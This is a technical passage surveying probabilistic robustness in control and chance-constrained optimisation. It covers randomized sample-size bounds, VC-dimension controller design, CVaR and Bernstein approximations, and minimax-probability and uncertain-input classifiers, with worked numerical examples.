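Exact worst-case analysis also turned out to be hard to compute. Bai, Tempo and Fu (1998), in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, cite proofs by Nemirovski in 1993, Braatz and colleagues in 1994, and others that it is NP-hard to calculate μ and to check the stability of interval matrices, whose entries can each vary within a range. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An efficient method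 for any NP-hard problem would give efficient methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

The problem is hard in general, but some cases are tractable. An engineer can often calculate an upper bound on μ, and a bound below 1 is enough to prove robust stability. Kharitonov had also shown in 1978 that if the coefficients of a polynomial vary independently within intervals, checking four particular polynomials is enough to determine whether the whole family is stable. But in most plants one physical parameter affects several coefficients. Treating the coefficients as independent then adds plants that cannot occur, and the controller has to stabilise those as well.

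Designing a controller is no easier than analysing one. Even for a single known plant, it is NP-hard to decide whether there is a feedback matrix with entries in given ranges that stabilises it, according to *Probabilistic solutions to some NP-hard matrix problems* (Vidyasagar and Blondel, 2001).

Even an exact answer can impose strict requirements on a design, because a few rare combinations of parameters may determine it. In *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, Lagoa and Barmish (2002) compare the bad parameter values to icicles, thin spikes that reach towards the nominal plant but fill little of the space. In one of their examples, a polynomial has 12 uncertain coefficients, and Kharitonov's theorem guarantees stability if each deviation is below 0.021. When they raised the limit to 0.03 and drew 100,000 sets of coefficients uniformly, about 0.05% were unstable. An engineer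 who insists on the guarantee must therefore buy more precise components or accept a more cautious controller to exclude these rare cases.

### Counting the unstable plants

Stengel and Ryan proposed estimating the probability of instability instead. The engineer chooses a probability distribution for the parameters, draws many plants at random, calculates each plant's eigenvalues, and counts the plants that have an eigenvalue with a positive real part. An earlier study of the Space Shuttle's flight control system had introduced this probability, and *Stochastic robustness of linear time-invariant control systems* (Stengel and Ryan, 1991) set out the procedure for a wider audience. (Ryan later published as Laura Ray.) The method works for any distribution, even when the parameters enter the equations in complicated ways. Stengel and Ryan suggested that designers either minimise this probability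 or make it small enough to meet a reliability specification, which is a chance constraint.

One of Stengel and Ryan's cases was a well-known example by John Doyle, in which a standard optimal controller stabilises an unstable plant but has little margin for error. The uncertain parameter ξ is the strength of the control action relative to its assumed value, so nominally ξ = 1. One version of the controller keeps the plant stable only while ξ is between 0.9243 and 1.0625. Stengel and Ryan drew 3,500 values of ξ from a normal distribution with mean 0.969 and standard deviation 0.094, and estimated the probability of instability at 0.48. With a uniform distribution from 0.875 to 1.0625, their estimate was 0.27. Because only one parameter is uncertain, the probabilities are easy to calculate directly, and they are about 0.476 and 0.263.

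They also tested a version with much higher gains, which tolerates far less variation. Its probability of instability was only 0.33, but they had narrowed the normal distribution by a factor of about 19 to match the smaller margin. With the original standard deviation, the probability rose to 0.96. The two controllers can be compared fairly only if both are tested on the same distribution of plants.

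The method is more useful with many parameters. Ryan and Stengel, in *Stochastic Stability and Performance Robustness of Linear Multivariable Systems* (1990), studied a flexible robot arm with 14 uncertain parameters, two varying by ±2% and the others by ±25%. None of 50,000 random versions of the arm was unstable, but in 1.47% of them (95% confidence interval 1.36% to 1.58%) the eigenvalues left the region that corresponds to a fast, well-damped response. When they simulated the full movement for 500 versions, 18.4% broke the limits they had set on the arm's path.

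These estimates also helped with design. Higher gains move the nominal eigenvalues further from instability but also spread out the eigenvalues of the other possible arms. Ryan and Stengel found an intermediate setting at which the probability of an inadequate stability margin reached a local minimum. In *Application of stochastic robustness to aircraft control systems*, Ray and Stengel used the probability of instability to assess three controllers for an aircraft with forward-swept wings.

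### How many plants to draw

In 1989 Stengel and Ryan expected the number of random draws needed to grow rapidly with the number of parameters. They compared random sampling with a grid, where testing ten values for each of ten parameters requires ten billion evaluations. A sample of 10,000 draws corresponds to a grid with fewer than three values per parameter. They noted that more work was needed on how much confidence small samples could justify.

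Confidence intervals like those they used for the robot arm do not depend on the number of parameters. Two papers independently gave an explicit sample size for the related problem of bounding the worst case with high probability: Khargonekar and Tikku's *Randomized algorithms for robust control analysis and synthesis have polynomial complexity* (1996) and Tempo, Bai and Dabbene's *Probabilistic robustness analysis* (1997).

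The proof is short. Fix the controller x, draw N plants independently, and let ĝ be the largest value of g(x, ξ) among them. Let v be the value at risk of g(x, ξ) at level 1 − ε, so that a random plant exceeds v with probability at most ε. If at least one drawn plant reaches v, then ĝ is at least v, and a new plant exceeds ĝ with probability at most ε. The sample can therefore mislead only if all N plants fall below v. Each does so with probability at most 1 − ε, so the probability that they all do is at most (1 − ε)^N. Requiring this to be no more than β and taking logarithms gives

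N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the formula gives a sample size of 688. If 688 random plants are all stable, the engineer can state with 99.9% confidence that the controller fails for at most 1% of plants. For the robot arm, 50,000 stable draws bound the probability of instability at about 0.014% with the same confidence.

Estimating a failure probability accurately takes many more draws. Hoeffding's inequality, which control papers usually call the Chernoff bound, limits the chance that the observed frequency differs from the true probability by more than τ to 2e^(−2Nτ²). Making this at most β requires

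N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2τ²)

For τ = 0.01 and β = 0.001 this is 38,005.

| ε or τ | Draws to bound the worst case | Draws to estimate a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 | 381 |
| 0.01 | 688 | 38,005 |
| 0.001 | 6,905 | 3,800,452 |

The figures in the table are for β = 0.001. Ten times more precision requires about ten times as many draws in the middle column and a hundred times as many in the last. Raising the confidence adds far fewer draws. For example, reducing β from one in a thousand to one in a million raises 688 to 1,375.

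Tremba, Calafiore and colleagues (2008) give an example of the larger calculation in *RACT*, a paper on their software for this kind of analysis. They used 38,005 draws to estimate the probability that a cubic polynomial with three uncertain parameters is stable, and obtained 0.4597. This example is simple enough to solve exactly, because the polynomial is stable when the product of two of the parameters exceeds 1, which has probability (2.1 − ln 3)/2.2, or 0.455. The estimate was therefore within the specified error of 0.01.

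Neither formula contains the number of uncertain parameters, because both proofs depend only on the value of g for each plant. An NP-hard analysis thus becomes a few hundred eigenvalue calculations, but only because the question has changed. Vidyasagar and Blondel point out that random testing can err only by concluding that all plants are stable when some are not, since any unstable plant it finds is a real counterexample.

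Bai and colleagues warn that the largest sampled value may be far from the true worst case. If there are ten parameters, each with a range of width 1, a draw within 0.05 of the worst point in every parameter must fall in a box with at most one ten-billionth of the total volume. The number of draws needed to get this close grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

One of their examples shows what sampling can miss. They took a polynomial with four parameters, each between −0.5 and 0.5, and drew 4,603 random cases from this box. All were stable, so with 99% confidence at most 0.1% of the box is unstable. They found that the box had at least 6,250,000 times the volume of the largest one that worst-case analysis could approve. But the polynomial has an eigenvalue of exactly zero whenever the first parameter equals 0.01, whatever the others are. Those cases form a slice with no volume,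 which random draws will almost never hit, but the first parameter must cross it if it drifts through its range. The least stable polynomial in the sample had an eigenvalue of about −0.000004, so a disturbance would take roughly 163,000 units of time to halve. An engineer can guard against this by requiring g to be below some negative number rather than just below zero.

### When the sample also chooses the controller

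Both formulas assume that the engineer fixed the controller before drawing the plants. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate controllers, each of which fails for slightly more than 1% of plants, and their failures are independent. Each has less than a 0.1% chance of passing all 688 tests. The chance that at least one passes is about 63%, so an engineer who searches for a controller that passes will probably find one, even though every candidate fails for more than 1% of plants.

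With a list of 1,000 candidate controllers, the engineer can divide β by 1,000, just as a planner can divide ε among the conditions of a joint constraint. This again raises the number of samples needed from 688 to 1,375. But a controller's gains usually vary continuously, so there are infinitely many candidates, and dividing β equally among them leaves nothing for each.

The control theorist Mathukumalli Vidyasagar found a way round this in statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule that fits a sample will also work on new data. Each controller has a set of plants for which it fails, and these sets form a family. In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had shown when the observed frequencies of all the sets in a family are simultaneously close to their true probabilities. The condition depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the family can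 pick out every possible subset. In the example with one gain, a controller fails for all ξ above x. Given two plants with different ξ, no such set contains only the one with the smaller ξ, so the VC dimension is 1.

For a family with VC dimension d, Vidyasagar and Blondel give the bound

P( for some controller, frequency and probability differ by more than τ ) ≤ 4(2eN/d)^d · e^(−Nτ²/8)

The exponential eventually outweighs the power of N, so a large enough sample is reliable for every controller in the family. The engineer can then choose a controller after seeing how all of them performed. Many stability tests reduce to polynomial inequalities in the parameters of the plant and controller. If a test uses t polynomials of degree at most r in the l controller parameters, d is at most 2l·log₂(4ert).

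The bound requires a very large sample. With two gains and four quadratic inequalities, d can be as high as 25. For τ = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the sample must then contain about 222,000 plants, compared with 381 for a controller fixed in advance.

Vidyasagar (2001), in *Randomized algorithms for robust controller synthesis using statistical learning theory*, turned the idea into a design method. As Koltchinskii, Abdallah and colleagues describe it in *Statistical Learning Control of Uncertain Systems*, the engineer draws a set of plants and a set of controllers at random, calculates each controller's average performance over the plants, and keeps the best controller. In one design problem, Vidyasagar's bound required more than 2 million samples. He used 200 and acknowledged that the guarantee no longer applied.

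Koltchinskii and colleagues also noticed that the method often did not need learning theory. If the engineer is satisfied with a controller that beats most of the others, a finite random set of controllers is enough, and simple counting covers a finite set. For example, with 99.9% confidence the best of 688 random controllers is in the top 1%. Estimating the failure probability of all 688 to within 0.1, again with 99.9% confidence, takes only 707 plants by Hoeffding's inequality. The VC bound becomes necessary when the engineer wants to search the whole continuous family for its true minimum. A controller in the top 1% may still be much worse than the best one, and the ranking depends on how the engineer drew the controllers. (For convex problems, later work found sample sizes that hold for a design optimised on the sample itself.)

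Here ideas moved from machine learning to control. Vidyasagar and Blondel say that the bounds on VC dimension they relied on came mostly from neural network researchers. There is less evidence that the control engineers borrowed from chance-constrained programming. They imposed the same kind of requirement as Charnes and Cooper, but the 17 references in Bai and colleagues' paper, which include Chernoff's 1952 work and several studies of robust control, include nothing on chance constraints.

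### Which distribution of plants?

Robust control theorists usually know only the ranges of the parameters, so they objected that any distribution over them is invented. In Doyle's example, changing the distribution nearly halved the probability of instability. Bai and colleagues point out that the failure probability can even be zero or one, if the distribution excludes all the bad plants or all the good ones.

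One answer is to read the probability under a uniform distribution as the share of the parameter box in which the controller fails, rather than as a forecast. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, say that the distribution sometimes describes how likely different situations are and sometimes only how much importance the designer gives them. Not treating the probability as a forecast is consistent, but a designer who does this cannot promise that 99% of the machines built will work.

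Barmish and Lagoa (1997), in *The Uniform Distribution*, offered a stronger reply. They considered a whole class of distributions instead of choosing one, and based the class on how manufactured parts vary. The parameters are independent, deviations above and below the nominal value are equally likely, and large deviations are no more likely than small ones. Suppose also that the set of good parameter values is convex and symmetric, so that reversing the sign of every deviation in a good plant gives another good plant. They proved that the uniform distribution then gives the lowest probability of success in the class. A success rate measured by uniform sampling is therefore a conservative estimate for every other distribution in the class.

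For example, suppose a single parameter ξ lies between −1 and 1, and the controller fails when |ξ| exceeds 0.9. The failure probability is 10% if ξ is uniformly distributed, but 1% if its density is triangular, peaking at zero and falling to zero at the ends.

For several parameters, any density that is symmetric and never rises away from the centre is a mixture of uniform densities on intervals from −t to t, much as a stepped pyramid is a stack of flat slabs. The probability of success is then an average of the probabilities under those uniform densities, so it cannot be below the smallest of them. Prékopa's work on log-concave distributions helps to show that the widest intervals give the smallest probability. If the other parameters are uniform and the good set is convex, the probability of success is a log-concave function of the remaining parameter. By symmetry, this function is equal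 at s and −s, so it is highest at the centre and never rises away from it. Widening the interval therefore only adds parameter values at which the probability of success is no higher than at those already inside.

Bai and colleagues objected that the good set is generally not convex and symmetric, and that without those properties uniform sampling can be too optimistic. Lagoa and Barmish describe an electrical circuit with two uncertain capacitors, whose output must stay below 96.3 volts. Uniform sampling over the capacitors' full ranges gave a success probability of 0.69. Their search for the least favourable distribution in the class found one that was uniform over a much smaller box around the nominal values. Its success probability was only 0.486, so the circuit would fail more often with more precisely made capacitors.

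A partial remedy is to apply the theorem to a smaller set that meets the conditions. For the polynomial with 12 uncertain coefficients, Lagoa and Barmish found a convex, symmetric set of stable cases and used uniform sampling to estimate its probability at 0.9969. The chance of stability is therefore at least that high for every distribution in the class, subject to a small sampling error. If the good set is convex but not symmetric, they keep only the plants whose mirror images are also good. This at most doubles the failure probability, which matters little if that probability is already small.

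The conditions on the distribution can also fail. A part that wears in one direction does not vary symmetrically, and a change in temperature can shift several parameters together. Lagoa and Barmish relax independence in one case, where the deviations lie in a ball and their density depends only on the distance from the centre and never increases with it. The uniform distribution on the ball is then the least favourable if the good set is star-shaped, meaning that it contains the line segment from the centre to each of its points. For an image classifier, the good set is star-shaped only if scaling down a harmless perturbation never makes it harmful, and training on a finite set of images does not ensure this.

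## 2000 to 2011: convex substitutes for a chance constraint, and the first classifiers built on them

Random sampling let control engineers estimate how often a given controller would fail. Optimisation is harder because the algorithm must search many candidate decisions for better ones while keeping the violation probability below ε. Nemirovski and Shapiro point out two obstacles to this, namely that the probability is often hard to compute and that the set of decisions satisfying the constraint may not be convex.

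Either obstacle can occur without the other. Lagoa, Li and Sznaier proved that if the coefficients in aᵀx ≤ b are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the feasible set is convex for every ε below 1/2. But the violation probability is then the volume of the part of a box cut off by a plane, and Khachiyan showed that no efficient algorithm can compute it to high precision unless P = NP. Sampling gives a rough estimate, but if ε is one in a million, seeing even a few failures takes millions of draws for each candidate. Normally distributed coefficients avoid both obstacles, as the deterministic equivalent of 1963 showed, but Nemirovski and Shapiro describe such cases as rare.

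A finite list of scenarios makes the probability easy to compute, but the optimisation problem can still be hard to solve. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe an exact method that gives each scenario a variable equal to 0 or 1. Setting the variable to 1 switches off that scenario's constraint, and the planner may switch off at most a share ε of the scenarios. With 100 equally likely scenarios and ε = 0.05, there are about 75 million ways to choose five to switch off. Good solvers rule out most of these choices without examining them, but the problem is NP-hard for joint constraints, even when only the right-hand sides are random.

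Much of the work after 2000 therefore replaced the chance constraint with a convex condition that is easier to handle. Such a condition is safe, meaning that every decision that satisfies it also satisfies the chance constraint, but it rejects some decisions that satisfy the chance constraint.

### Bounding a probability by an average

Let Z = g(x, ξ) be the loss, so that the constraint fails when Z is above zero. The violation probability is the average of a step function that equals 1 when Z > 0 and 0 otherwise, and this step is not convex. Nemirovski and Shapiro replace it with a convex function ψ that never lies below it. They call ψ a generating function, and require it to be nonnegative, never decreasing, equal to 1 at zero and greater than 1 for positive arguments. For any scale t > 0, ψ(Z/t) is then at least 1 when the constraint fails and at least 0 when it holds. Taking averages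 gives

V(x) ≤ E[ ψ( g(x, ξ)/t ) ]

If the right-hand side is at most ε for some t, the decision satisfies the chance constraint. Multiplying by t turns this into

t·E[ ψ( g(x, ξ)/t ) ] − tε ≤ 0 for some t > 0

The multiplication makes the left-hand side convex in x and t together whenever g is convex in x, so an algorithm can optimise the decision and the scale at the same time. After circulating a first version of their paper, Nemirovski and Shapiro learned that Pinter had already proposed a bound of this kind with an exponential ψ. Pinter fixed the scale beforehand, so their main contribution was to make it a variable.

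A smaller ψ gives a tighter bound. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so ψ(z) ≥ 1 + az, where a is the slope at zero. If a were zero, ψ would never be less than 1 and the bound would be useless. Since ψ is also nonnegative, it is at least [1 + az]₊, where the brackets replace negative values with zero. Changing a has the same effect as changing t, so we can set a = 1. The tightest generating function is therefore [1 + z]₊.

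### Conditional value at risk and its price

With this choice of ψ, the condition becomes E[Z + t]₊ − tε ≤ 0. Dividing by ε and writing τ for −t gives τ + (1/ε)·E[Z − τ]₊ ≤ 0. The smallest possible value of the left-hand side is the conditional value at risk:

CVaR(Z; 1 − ε) = min over τ of { τ + (1/ε)·E[Z − τ]₊ }

The safe substitute for the chance constraint is thus CVaR(g(x, ξ); 1 − ε) ≤ 0. The formula comes from *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999) by Rockafellar and Uryasev, who wanted a better way to limit losses on investment portfolios. As τ rises, the formula's first term grows at rate 1 and its second shrinks at rate P(Z > τ)/ε. These rates balance when Z exceeds τ with probability ε, which makes τ the value at risk. The second term is then the average amount by which the worst outcomes exceed τ, so the two terms add up to the average of the worst outcomes.

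The formula lets an algorithm minimise over x and τ together without knowing the value at risk beforehand. With N sampled scenarios and a loss that is linear in x, Rockafellar and Uryasev reduce the problem to a linear programme. Each scenario gets an extra variable uⱼ that must be at least zero and at least g(x, ξⱼ) − τ, and the programme minimises τ plus the sum of the uⱼ divided by εN. Value at risk calculated from scenarios can have many local minima, so an algorithm that improves a portfolio in small steps may stop at a poor solution. Rockafellar and Uryasev note that similar measures had already appeared in stochastic programming, including some in a 1995 book by Prékopa.

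A small example shows how much the substitute can cost. Suppose a design has a loss of −1 in 96 of 100 cases and a loss of 30 in the other four. The requirement "loss at most 0" fails in 4% of cases, so the design satisfies a chance constraint with ε = 0.05. The worst 5% of cases consist of the four with a loss of 30 and one with a loss of −1, so

CVaR = (4 × 30 − 1)/5 = 23.8

This is far above zero, so the design fails the substitute constraint. The design would pass only if the loss in the four bad cases were at most 0.25, or if a loss of 30 occurred in no more than about 0.16% of cases.

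No other generating function would help. The average loss in the example is 0.24, and the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, so E[ψ(Z/t)] is at least ψ(0.24/t), which is more than 1. The method therefore gives a bound above 100% for a failure probability of 4%, as it will for any design with a positive average loss.

Rejecting the design makes sense for a company that has to pay the 30, because the design loses money on average, but it is a mistake if the specification only concerns whether a limit holds.

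The example also shows why the definition needs care when a distribution has jumps. The value at risk is −1. The average of all losses at or above −1 is 0.24 and the average of those strictly above it is 30, but neither is the average over the worst 5%. Rockafellar and Uryasev avoided this difficulty in 1999 by assuming a loss distribution without jumps, then extended the theory to distributions built from scenarios in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002).

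### The Bernstein approximation

CVaR is the tightest substitute in its class, but it can be hard to compute. Nemirovski (2012), in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, says that CVaR has an explicit formula essentially only when the distribution is known and sits on a moderate number of points. Otherwise a planner has to estimate CVaR by simulation, which becomes impractical when ε is very small.

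Nemirovski and Shapiro therefore also use the generating function e^z. It is never smaller than [1 + z]₊, so the bound is looser, but exponentials turn sums into products. Suppose the loss is g₀(x) + ξ₁g₁(x) + … + ξ_d g_d(x) with independent ξⱼ. The average of the exponential is then a product with one factor for each ξⱼ, and taking logarithms gives the condition

min over t > 0 of { g₀(x) + t·Σⱼ Λⱼ( gⱼ(x)/t ) + t·ln(1/ε) } ≤ 0

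where Λⱼ(s) = ln E[e^(sξⱼ)]. Each Λⱼ involves only one random quantity and is easy to calculate for many common distributions. Nemirovski and Shapiro named this the Bernstein approximation after the mathematician Sergei Bernstein, who used the same idea to bound the probability of large deviations in sums.

The method can also work with partial information. If the planner knows only that each ξⱼ is independent and lies between −1 and 1, the Bernstein approximation reduces to worst-case design. If the planner also knows that each ξⱼ has mean zero, a simplified form of the bound is

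g₀(x) + √(2 ln(1/ε)) · √( g₁(x)² + … + g_d(x)² ) ≤ 0

For example, suppose 100 independent errors each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a designer wants a margin that their sum exceeds at most 5% of the time. Worst-case design gives a margin of 100, the simplified bound gives 24.5, and the smallest margin that meets the 5% limit is 16. The worst-case margin grows in proportion to the number of errors, while the bound's margin grows only with its square root, so the saving increases as errors are added.

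Nemirovski and Shapiro tested the Bernstein approximation on an artificial investment problem with 64 risky assets and cash. They sought to maximise the profit that a portfolio would reach with at least 95% probability. Worst-case design kept everything in cash and earned nothing. The Bernstein portfolio had a target profit of 5.86 cents per dollar and fell short in 0.2% of 10,000 simulations, well below the 5% allowed. To use more of the allowed risk, they raised the ε in the approximation until the simulated failure rate came close to the real limit. With a nominal ε of 0.3, the target profit rose to 6.89 cents and the portfolio fell short in 4.3% of simulations. They calculated that no portfolio could reach more than 7.99 cents with the required probability, so the adjusted portfolio achieved at least 86% of the best possible result.

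This adjustment works only when ε is large enough to check by simulation. The unadjusted approximation has no such limit, and with ε = 0.001 it still guaranteed 4.45 cents. Its main weakness is the assumption of independence, which Nemirovski calls the bottleneck of the method. A planner can sometimes satisfy this assumption by writing correlated quantities as combinations of independent factors, as in the investment problem, where eight common factors affected every return.

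Nemirovski also shows that, under mild conditions, any safe convex substitute for a linear chance constraint is equivalent to worst-case design over some convex set of values of ξ. This set reflects the probabilities and may be much smaller than the full range of ξ. For the simplified Bernstein bound, the set is a ball of radius √(2 ln(1/ε)).

### When only the mean and covariance are known

All these calculations require knowing more about the distribution than its mean and variance. A distributionally robust chance constraint, which Geng and Xie call ambiguous, must hold for every distribution in a stated family. One such family contains every distribution under which no event is more than k times as likely as under a reference distribution, where k is fixed. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that, for small enough ε, the planner only has to divide ε by k and satisfy the constraint under the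 reference distribution. A supplier who thinks shortages might be twice as likely as the normal model predicts can use ε = 0.025 instead of 0.05 and stock 119.6 units.

A much larger family contains every distribution with a given mean and covariance. Let W be a random quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let k and u be positive. Whenever W ≥ k, the ratio (W + u)²/(k + u)² is at least 1, so

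P(W ≥ k) ≤ E[(W + u)²]/(k + u)² = (1 + u²)/(k + u)²

Choosing u = 1/k makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives 1/(1 + k²). This is at most ε when k is at least √((1 − ε)/ε). The constraint aᵀx ≤ b therefore holds with probability at least 1 − ε, for every distribution of a with mean ā and covariance Σ, if

āᵀx + √((1 − ε)/ε) · √(xᵀΣx) ≤ b

The formula is the deterministic equivalent for normal data, except that a larger multiplier replaces Φ⁻¹(1 − ε). This multiplier is never negative, so the condition is convex for every ε between 0 and 1. Calafiore and El Ghaoui developed the theory of linear programmes with such constraints in 2006.

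At ε = 0.05 the multiplier rises from 1.645 under the normal distribution to 4.359. A refinery that uses equal amounts of two crudes and has 100 hours of processing time can then plan 61.9 batches instead of 81.1. For the supplier, whose demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the multipliers compare as follows.

| Condition | Multiplier at ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | Stock at ε = 0.05 |
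|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chance constraint, normal demand | 1.645 | 2.326 | 3.090 | 116.4 |
| CVaR, normal demand | 2.063 | 2.665 | 3.367 | 120.6 |
| Bernstein, normal demand | 2.448 | 3.035 | 3.717 | 124.5 |
| Every distribution with this mean and standard deviation | 4.359 | 9.950 | 31.607 | 143.6 |

No smaller multiplier would be safe for the whole family. Demand that is 143.6 on 5% of days and 97.7 on the rest has the required mean and standard deviation, and any smaller stock would leave the supplier short on the high-demand days. But few suppliers face demand like that. If demand is normal, a stock of 143.6 runs out on about seven days in a million.

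The multiplier also grows quickly as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01 the supplier would need 199.5 units, more than the 150 that would be enough in the worst case if demand always lies between 50 and 150. A planner who knows this range but ignores it can therefore choose a more cautious design than the worst case requires.

### Classifiers with a guaranteed error rate

Machine learning researchers were using this formula before Calafiore and El Ghaoui's paper appeared. In 2001, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui, Bhattacharyya and colleagues introduced the minimax probability machine, a method for separating two classes of data with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. The method, described in *Minimax Probability Machine*, uses the mean and covariance of each class and assumes nothing else about the distributions.

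Let an input z from one class have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and let an input from the other have mean μ₂ and covariance Σ₂. The classifier assigns z to the first class if wᵀz ≥ b and to the second otherwise. The method chooses the weights w and threshold b to make ε as small as possible while requiring, for every pair of distributions with those means and covariances,

P( wᵀz ≥ b ) ≥ 1 − ε for the first class

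P( wᵀz ≤ b ) ≥ 1 − ε for the second class

These are distributionally robust chance constraints in which ε is the quantity to minimise. With k = √((1 − ε)/ε), they become

wᵀμ₁ − b ≥ k√(wᵀΣ₁w) and b − wᵀμ₂ ≥ k√(wᵀΣ₂w)

Adding the two inequalities eliminates b. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not change the classifier, so we can also require wᵀ(μ₁ − μ₂) = 1. The largest possible k is then the reciprocal of the smallest value of

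√(wᵀΣ₁w) + √(wᵀΣ₂w)

This is a second-order cone programme, a convex problem in which each constraint requires the length of a vector to be at most the value of a linear expression. Standard software solves such problems efficiently. Lanckriet and colleagues also give a version with kernels, functions that let the method draw curved boundaries.

If there is a single feature, the class means are 10 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 3, then k = 10/(1 + 3) = 2.5, and the threshold lies 2.5 standard deviations from each mean. The error rate is guaranteed to be at most 1/(1 + 2.5²), or 13.8%. If both classes are normal, the best threshold by this criterion is the same, but the error rate is only 0.6%. With many features, assuming normal data also changes the predicted error rate but not the boundary.

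Lanckriet and colleagues tested the method on five standard datasets, training on 90% of each and testing on the rest, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The table gives their results for straight boundaries. The normal column shows the accuracy that each guarantee's k would imply for normally distributed data.

| Dataset | Guaranteed accuracy | Accuracy implied by normal data | Accuracy on test data |
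|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm (artificial) | 80.2% | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 90.5% | 85.4% |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 75.0% | 73.8% |
| Sonar | 62.4% | 90.1% | 75.1% |

The guarantee held on every dataset but was sometimes too weak to be useful. One guarantee was 31.2%, which is worse than guessing, although the classifier was right almost three quarters of the time. The normal formula was much closer on four of the five datasets, but it was too optimistic on all five, by 15 points on the sonar data.

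The guarantee also depends on knowing the true means and covariances, which Lanckriet and colleagues had to estimate from the training data. In the journal version, *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (2002), they allow for errors in these estimates by modifying the input data. The minimax probability machine was competitive with the support vector machine, a leading classifier of the time that finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. When both used curved boundaries, the minimax probability machine was more accurate on two of the five datasets and less accurate on three.

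The paper's eight references include work on probability inequalities and convex optimisation but nothing by Charnes and Cooper or other early writers on chance constraints. The mathematics and El Ghaoui's later work on chance-constrained programmes show the link to the older field more clearly than the paper's citations do.

### Classifiers for uncertain inputs

The minimax probability machine limits the error rate over new inputs from each class. In *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006) instead treated each training input as uncertain and required the classifier to label it correctly with high probability. This is closer to the later idea of resisting random perturbations. The same three researchers had done this for normally distributed uncertainty in a 2004 paper.

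Let the uncertain input zᵢ have mean z̄ᵢ, covariance Σᵢ and label yᵢ, equal to +1 or −1. An ordinary support vector machine requires yᵢ(wᵀzᵢ − b) ≥ 1 − sᵢ, where sᵢ ≥ 0 is a slack variable that allows some violations, and minimises ½‖w‖² plus a penalty proportional to the total slack. Shivaswamy and colleagues replaced the requirement with

P( yᵢ(wᵀzᵢ − b) ≥ 1 − sᵢ ) ≥ 1 − ε

which leads to

yᵢ(wᵀz̄ᵢ − b) ≥ 1 − sᵢ + k√(wᵀΣᵢw)

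The multiplier k is Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) if the uncertainty is normal and √((1 − ε)/ε) if the constraint must hold for every distribution with the same mean and covariance. The result is again a second-order cone programme.

Shivaswamy and colleagues mainly applied their classifiers to missing data. The usual remedy, imputation, replaces each missing value with an estimate but does not account for the estimate's error. They used a statistical model to estimate both the missing values and their covariance, so the classifier needed a larger margin for inputs whose missing values were more uncertain. For an input missing one feature with an estimated standard deviation of 0.5 and a weight of 2, the extra margin is 1.6 under the normal distribution and 4.4 under the distributionally robust version. They report that their classifiers outperformed imputation on real datasets.

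Like the deterministic equivalent for normal data, this constraint is equivalent to worst-case design over an ellipsoid, centred on z̄ᵢ and scaled by k. If the uncertainty is equal in all directions, with standard deviation σ, the ellipsoid is a ball of radius kσ. For a linear classifier, a chance constraint on such random noise is therefore equivalent to worst-case design over a ball, the kind of set that Mądry and colleagues later used in adversarial training.

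For ε = 0.05, that ball has a radius of only 1.645σ, while a normally distributed perturbation of a 784-pixel image has a length of about 28σ. Random noise spreads over all 784 directions, and only its component along w can change the classification. A linear classifier can therefore withstand 95% of these random perturbations and still fail under a well-chosen one of length 1.7σ.

Shivaswamy and colleagues also proposed two ways to measure the error on an uncertain input. The worst-case error is 1 if any point in the ellipsoid falls on the wrong side of the boundary, and 0 otherwise. The expected error is the share of the ellipsoid on the wrong side, which they estimated by drawing many points uniformly from it. These measures were precursors of adversarial accuracy and probabilistic robustness, which researchers later applied to neural networks. Shivaswamy and colleagues also cite Calafiore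 and Campi's theorem on sampled constraints, borrowed directly from the control literature, as another way to train such classifiers.

Ben-Tal, Bhadra and colleagues (2010), in *Chance constrained uncertain classification via robust optimization*, started from the same chance constraint but used Bernstein bounds to make it convex. In the simplest case, the features of an input vary independently, feature j stays within rᵢⱼ of its mean, and nothing more is known. Nemirovski and Shapiro's simplified bound then gives

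yᵢ(wᵀz̄ᵢ − b) ≥ 1 − sᵢ + √(2 ln(1/ε)) · √( Σⱼ rᵢⱼ²wⱼ² )

Whether this improves on the mean-and-covariance version depends on ε. Suppose the features vary uniformly within their ranges, with standard deviations rᵢⱼ/√3. At ε = 0.05, the extra margin is 2.45 times the final square root for the Bernstein method and 2.52 times for the mean-and-covariance method. At ε = 0.01, the multiples are 3.03 and 5.74. Ben-Tal and colleagues report that their classifiers outperformed the best existing methods in many cases. The Bernstein margin is safe only if the features vary independently, which may be a reasonable assumption for separate laboratory measurements but is doubtful for neighbouring pixels in a photograph.

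## 2005 to 2011: designing controllers from sampled constraints

The convex substitutes for a chance constraint require some knowledge of the uncertain quantities, such as their covariance or independence. A control engineer often has a simulator that can produce random plants but no usable formula for their distribution, so random sampling is a natural fit. The simple sample-size formulas of the 1990s applied only to a controller chosen before the plants were sampled, and the bounds from learning theory could require hundreds of thousands of plants. *Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) gave a much simpler guarantee for convex problems, and *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) applied it to control.

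This work explicitly builds on chance-constrained programming. The 2005 paper presents robust optimisation and chance-constrained optimisation as the two main approaches to uncertain constraints, and Campi's later papers credit Charnes and Cooper with starting chance-constrained optimisation. Few control theorists had used that literature before. Garatti and Campi suggest in *Modulating Robustness in Control Design* (2013) that this was because robust control grew out of concern for stability, where engineers would not accept a compromise based on probability, and because there were no practical algorithms for finding chance-constrained designs.

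### Two different probabilities

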